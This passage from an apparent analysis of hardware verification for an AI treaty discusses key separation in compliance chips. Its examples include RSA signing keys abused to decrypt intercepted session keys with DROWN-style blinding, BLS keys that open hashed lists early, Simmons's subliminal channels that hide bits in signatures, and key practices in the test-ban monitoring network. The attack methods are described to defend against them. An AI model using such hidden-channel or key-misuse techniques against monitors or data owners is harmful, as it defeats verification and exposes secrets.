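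The attack requires BLS signatures for both jobs. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, whose signatures don't decrypt anything. A designer might still prefer BLS for a treaty because it can combine several authorities' signatures into one short signature. The prover must also know the release string in advance, which it normally will, and the server must sign submitted numbers without a label.

The inspectorate should block the attack by giving the time lock its own key and using that key only to sign release strings, never before their dates. Labels on licences would also prevent early decryption, but anyone who stole the shared key could still open the list and issue licences. An ordinary salted hash would be better for such a list, because no signature can open it. The inspectorate could refuse to reveal the list later, but the refusal would itself look suspicious.

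### When the inspectorate is the attacker

A device key with two jobs could expose the prover's legitimate secrets, such as model weights, to the inspectorate. In a constructed example, chips send each other session keys encrypted with RSA, and each chip signs the inspectorate's challenges with the same RSA key it uses to decrypt session keys. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that intercept data exchanged between chips, so we can assume the inspectorate has recorded the encrypted session keys.

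RSA signing and decryption are the same calculation, so a chip that signs challenges without hashing or padding them would also decrypt session keys that were encrypted to its signing key. The inspectorate could send a recorded ciphertext as a challenge, and the signature it got back would be the session key.

The prover might notice that the challenge matches an intercepted ciphertext. To hide the match, the inspectorate can multiply the ciphertext before sending it, as in DROWN, and undo the multiplication in the chip's answer. The prover sees only an ordinary challenge and a valid signature, but the inspectorate can read the traffic between the chips, which may include the weights.

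Standard RSA signatures prevent this because they hash the challenge first. A chip with an elliptic-curve key would have a similar weakness if it answered challenges by raising them to the power of its private key, which a host could make the TPM do. The prover should therefore insist that the chip never decrypts anything with the key it uses to answer the inspectorate.

Inspector keys can also give the inspectorate too much power over the prover. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification mechanisms that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That requirement does little if the key that one inspector uses to send challenges can also approve software. An inspector allowed only to ask what a chip is running could then install a program that copies the weights. If the prover stopped trusting that key, it would also have to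 stop answering challenges, which would look like a violation.

Licensing requires data to leave the building even when its keys are well separated. Petrie notes that the random numbers in his design amount to about 10 kilobytes and may raise concerns about leaks, especially in data centres with no outside connection. If each of 100,000 chips sent this much twice a day, 2 gigabytes would leave every day. The prover can't tell random numbers from encrypted secrets by looking at them, so it has to trust the circuits that generate them.

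### Simmons and the hidden channel

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on the same conflict during the Cold War. Sandia was developing seismic stations that one superpower could place on the other's territory to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring state needed to know that the host had not altered the data. The host wanted to read everything the station sent, to check that it was not being used to spy. The station therefore had to authenticate its data without encrypting them.

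Simmons then found that the authentication itself could carry secrets. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a protocol that the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Ten bits hidden in a signature would be enough to identify one of the silos.

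Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* describes a type of system in which hidden bits replace some of the bits that protect against forgery. If $l$ of a message's $r$ authentication bits carry a secret, only $r - l$ still protect it. With 20 authentication bits, a forger succeeds about once in a million attempts, and hiding ten bits raises this to about once in a thousand. The host can read the whole message and still not notice the hidden bits. In *A Secure Subliminal Channel*, Simmons recalls showing that even detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the authentication algorithm.

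Schnorr signatures can carry much more if the recipient knows the signing key. A signature contains $s = w + ex$, so anyone who knows $x$ can compute the signing nonce $w = s - ex$. In the group of order 11, with $x = 3$, $e = 4$ and $s = 9$, the nonce is $9 - 12 = -3$, or 8 modulo 11. The device could therefore report silo 8 to the recipient by choosing 8 as its signing nonce. A real signature has room for about 256 bits, which the device could encrypt so that they look random.

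An inspectorate should therefore not keep copies of device keys, even as backups. This closes the wide channel but leaves a narrow one, because a device can keep trying signing nonces until the last bits of the signature encode its message. Sending ten bits this way takes about a thousand attempts. Separate keys don't prevent this, so the prover also needs to inspect how the device chooses its nonces.

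It is unclear how serious the danger was in 1978. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the US National Security Agency (NSA) assumed that the method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. The post also mentions a reader who doubts Simmons's account of the treaty background.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presents what Simmons considered a complete solution to that problem. It links two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody has to keep any of the data secret, and a forgery would go undetected only if all the parties colluded. The scheme separates keys by owner instead of by purpose. A treaty chip would need both kinds of separation, because a key with two jobs is dangerous even to the state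 that owns it.

### Keys in the nuclear-test-ban network

The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is probably the closest existing parallel. Stations in many countries send seismic, radionuclide and other data to a centre in Vienna. A Sandia paper from 1996, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, recommended public-key authentication for data from the stations and for commands sent to them. It also recommended dividing trust in key management among several parties. Public keys suit a treaty with many members because they let each member check the data without also being able to forge them, which a shared secret key would allow.

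The network uses different keys for data and commands. Each station signs its data with a private key held in tamper-resistant hardware. The centre signs commands, such as an instruction to calibrate a seismometer, and the station verifies them before acting. A host state that misused the station's key could falsify data from that station, but it could not send valid commands to other stations.

*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, almost certainly describes the same network in its early years, although it doesn't name the organisation. Several governments preferred DSA, a signature algorithm whose keys can't encrypt, because they worried about spreading encryption technology. Their choice also ruled out using a station's signature to decrypt a message, although they weren't thinking of cross-protocol attacks.

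The safeguards depended heavily on people. A team at each site generated the station's key pair, and a minimum number of operators had to approve the certificate. Stations accepted commands only from people with valid certificates. The designers also wanted several people to sign the same command, but had not yet implemented this when Crawford and Chadwick wrote. A station that had not received notice that someone's authority had been revoked might still accept that person's commands.

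In one preliminary plan, a station replacing its data key would also use the old key to countersign the certificate request for the new one. To exploit this, a host would need the station to sign, as ordinary data, something that also worked as a certificate request. The host can alter a seismometer's readings by shaking the ground nearby, but it could hardly control them well enough to encode a new public key. The risk would be greater if the station also signed text that the host could write, such as maintenance notes.

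Some equipment also uses one key for two kinds of data message. Stations send data in signed frames, which contain a signed subframe for each sensor channel. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes a digitiser (a device that converts sensor readings into digital data) that signs both with the same private key. A host would probably gain little by passing one off as the other, since both contain readings from the same device.

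The network still relies on trained staff to manage its keys. In April 2026, CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught operators to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. Crawford and Chadwick don't explain which key, if any, signs a station's reply to a command, or whether data and certificate requests carry distinct labels, and an AI treaty would have to specify both.

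### Equipment with two users

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sometimes shares monitoring equipment, including cameras and seals, with another authority at nuclear sites, such as Euratom, but each has to reach its own conclusions. As with the test-ban stations, a private signing key inside the device would let both authorities check the data, and neither could forge the other's evidence.

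Commands are harder to share, because if each authority can change the camera's settings with its own key, either can switch off a view that the other needs. The device could require both authorities to sign such changes, or record every command in a signed log that both can read. The test-ban network is not evidence of which arrangement IAEA equipment uses, because the network's stations report to a single organisation.
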